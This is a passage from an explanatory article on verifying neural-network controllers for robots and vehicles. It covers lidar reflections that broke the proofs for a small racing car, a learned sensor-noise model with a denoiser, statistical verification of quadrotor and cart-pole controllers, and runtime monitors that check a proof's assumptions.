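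The training algorithm better distinguishes the safer controllers from the rest. With the surfaces uncovered, the six TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs and the six DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. This complicates another of the study's suggestions, that a controller which needs smaller pieces is less robust and so more likely to crash. Controllers proved with 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces. But the 0.5-centimetre group includes all six TD3 controllers, and its only DDPG controller was safe in 2 of 10 runs.

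If a proof rules out crashes from every permitted start, a single crash into a wall from one of those starts shows that something is missing from the model. Of two verified controllers, one had no safe runs out of ten and the other had two.

### Rays that found no wall

The model omitted reflections. When a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface, little or none of it returns to the sensor, and the lidar reports its maximum distance, as if there were open space in that direction. The network may then steer the car into the wall. Reflections caused crashes even in the covered hallway, because the team could not eliminate them all.

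The team reproduced the effect in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. They tested four controllers this way. The DDPG controller with no safe uncovered runs was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and another DDPG controller was safe in 51%. Two TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. The team tried adding measurement noise and varying the starting conditions, but could not train a controller that coped with these faults. A missing ray can change a reading by several metres, far more than ordinary noise does.

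The proofs modelled the full feedback loop, but the lidar model allowed exactly one scan in each state, with no error. It therefore did not over-approximate the real sensor, and a "safe" verdict was not guaranteed to hold for the real car. Reflections were the largest violation of the model, but unreflected rays also deviated from it. In a test with the car standing still, more than 90% of the unreflected rays were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. The team thinks errors in measuring the car's heading caused most of the larger deviations.

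### Verifying against a learned noise model

Waite and colleagues kept the original lidar equations and added a neural network that predicts which rays will go missing. Its inputs are the car's position and heading and the scan that the equations predict. If the network marks a ray as missing, the model replaces that ray's reading with the maximum distance. The team trained the network on recordings of 115 real runs. The recordings contained no positions, so the team first estimated them from the scans.

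A classifier suits this task because reflections are abrupt. If a network were trained to output distances directly, its output would vary smoothly between "wall" and "no wall" and include many readings that never occur. These readings would cause spurious counterexamples.

This model also captures how errors in successive scans are related. Missing rays depend on the car's position, so a shiny door affects one scan after another as the car passes. The Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft lost this relationship because it drew a new error at every step.

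The team then trained a small network, called a "denoiser", to restore the missing distances before the controller reads them. With the denoiser, Verisig proved that one of the TD3 controllers takes the corner safely from the same 20-centimetre range. The proof required 8,236 pieces at about three hours each, or 2.8 years if run one after another.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the noise model, which only approximates the real sensor noise. The version used in the proof marked every ray correctly in 87% of scans, and those scans were its training data, because the team had too few runs to set some aside for testing. For the verified controller without the denoiser, the model predicted that 92% of runs would be safe, and 90% were safe on the real car. For one of the DDPG controllers, it predicted 88%, but the real figure was 40%. The model also describes the reflections of only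 one hallway, so a new glass door would invalidate it. Waite and colleagues did not drive the car with the denoiser, so it is unknown whether this proof carries over to the real car better than the original.

### Hardware tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent hardware tests have mostly used statistical verification, in which a program runs a controller in many randomly chosen simulated scenarios. If the controller passes 459 scenarios in a row, this supports the claim, with 99% confidence, that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios, because a controller with a higher failure rate would have a less than 1% chance of passing them all. This guarantee applies only to the simulator and the chosen distribution of scenarios.

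Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained networks for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor. They gradually widened the range of starting states, checking the network statistically at each stage. On the real machines, they compared these networks with a linear controller with a mathematical proof of stability. All the controllers balanced the pole. With a large fan blowing at the quadrotor, the networks completed the course but the linear controller failed.

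This result is consistent with the linear controller's proof, which assumed that the drone behaves exactly like a linear model with no disturbances. The networks had a weaker kind of guarantee, but it came from a simulator closer to the real drone. A network that had passed only the first stage of the statistical check, with a narrow range of starts, also failed to balance the pole. Curcio and colleagues therefore proposed the size of the verified range as a measure of whether a controller is ready to use.

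That measure failed in a test published two months later. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs for very small networks. In one, the network flies the quadrotor alone, and in the other, it adds corrections to a linear controller. In simulation, all ten networks of the combined design passed the statistical check, against seven of ten for the other design, and the combined design's verified ranges were larger on average. On the real quadrotor, the network flying alone completed the course, while the combined design crashed at both control rates tested.

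Cao and colleagues blame the linear part, which they designed for an approximate model of the drone. The combined design had again done better in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator, where the mismatch was small.

The gap can also be much smaller. *ROVER* (2025) reports that a TurtleBot3 took a smoother path to its goal after its developers used verification results to retrain it, although the retrained robot turned more often than it had in simulation.

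### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

Engineers cannot anticipate every object, such as a shiny door, that might violate the proof's assumptions, but a program called a runtime monitor can watch for signs that an assumption has failed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes deriving these monitors from the verification itself, so that they check some of the conditions the proof depends on.

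ModelPlex turns a verified model into conditions that a program can test against measurements. In the earlier car-following example, a monitor could compare successive measurements of the gap and raise an alarm if they show the car in front braking, which would violate the proof's assumption that it never brakes. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a model of a car on a highway avoids collisions for an unlimited time. They used ModelPlex to connect this proof to concrete neural controllers and also examined the differences between their model and the simulator.

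Monitors have had some success on hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, and tests on a physical rig exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The same report describes an underwater vehicle that handles uncertain conditions by computing reachable sets during operation.

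The lidar equations of Ivanov and colleagues could be used to build a monitor for the racing car, though they did not build one. The car's position and heading are three unknown numbers and a scan gives 21 distances, so most of the scan is redundant. A program could estimate the three numbers from the rays that agree with each other, then flag any ray that reads 5 metres where the model predicts a nearer wall. This could reveal a reflection in one scan, while the certificate monitors described earlier often needed hundreds of observations.

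An alarm is useful only if the car still has a safe action available. At top speed the car travels 24 centimetres between scans, and mid-corner it may already be too close to a wall to stop. The backup action would need its own proof, covering every state in which an alarm can occur. Some faults would also not trigger the alarm, such as an error that changes all 21 distances to match a different position in the hallway.
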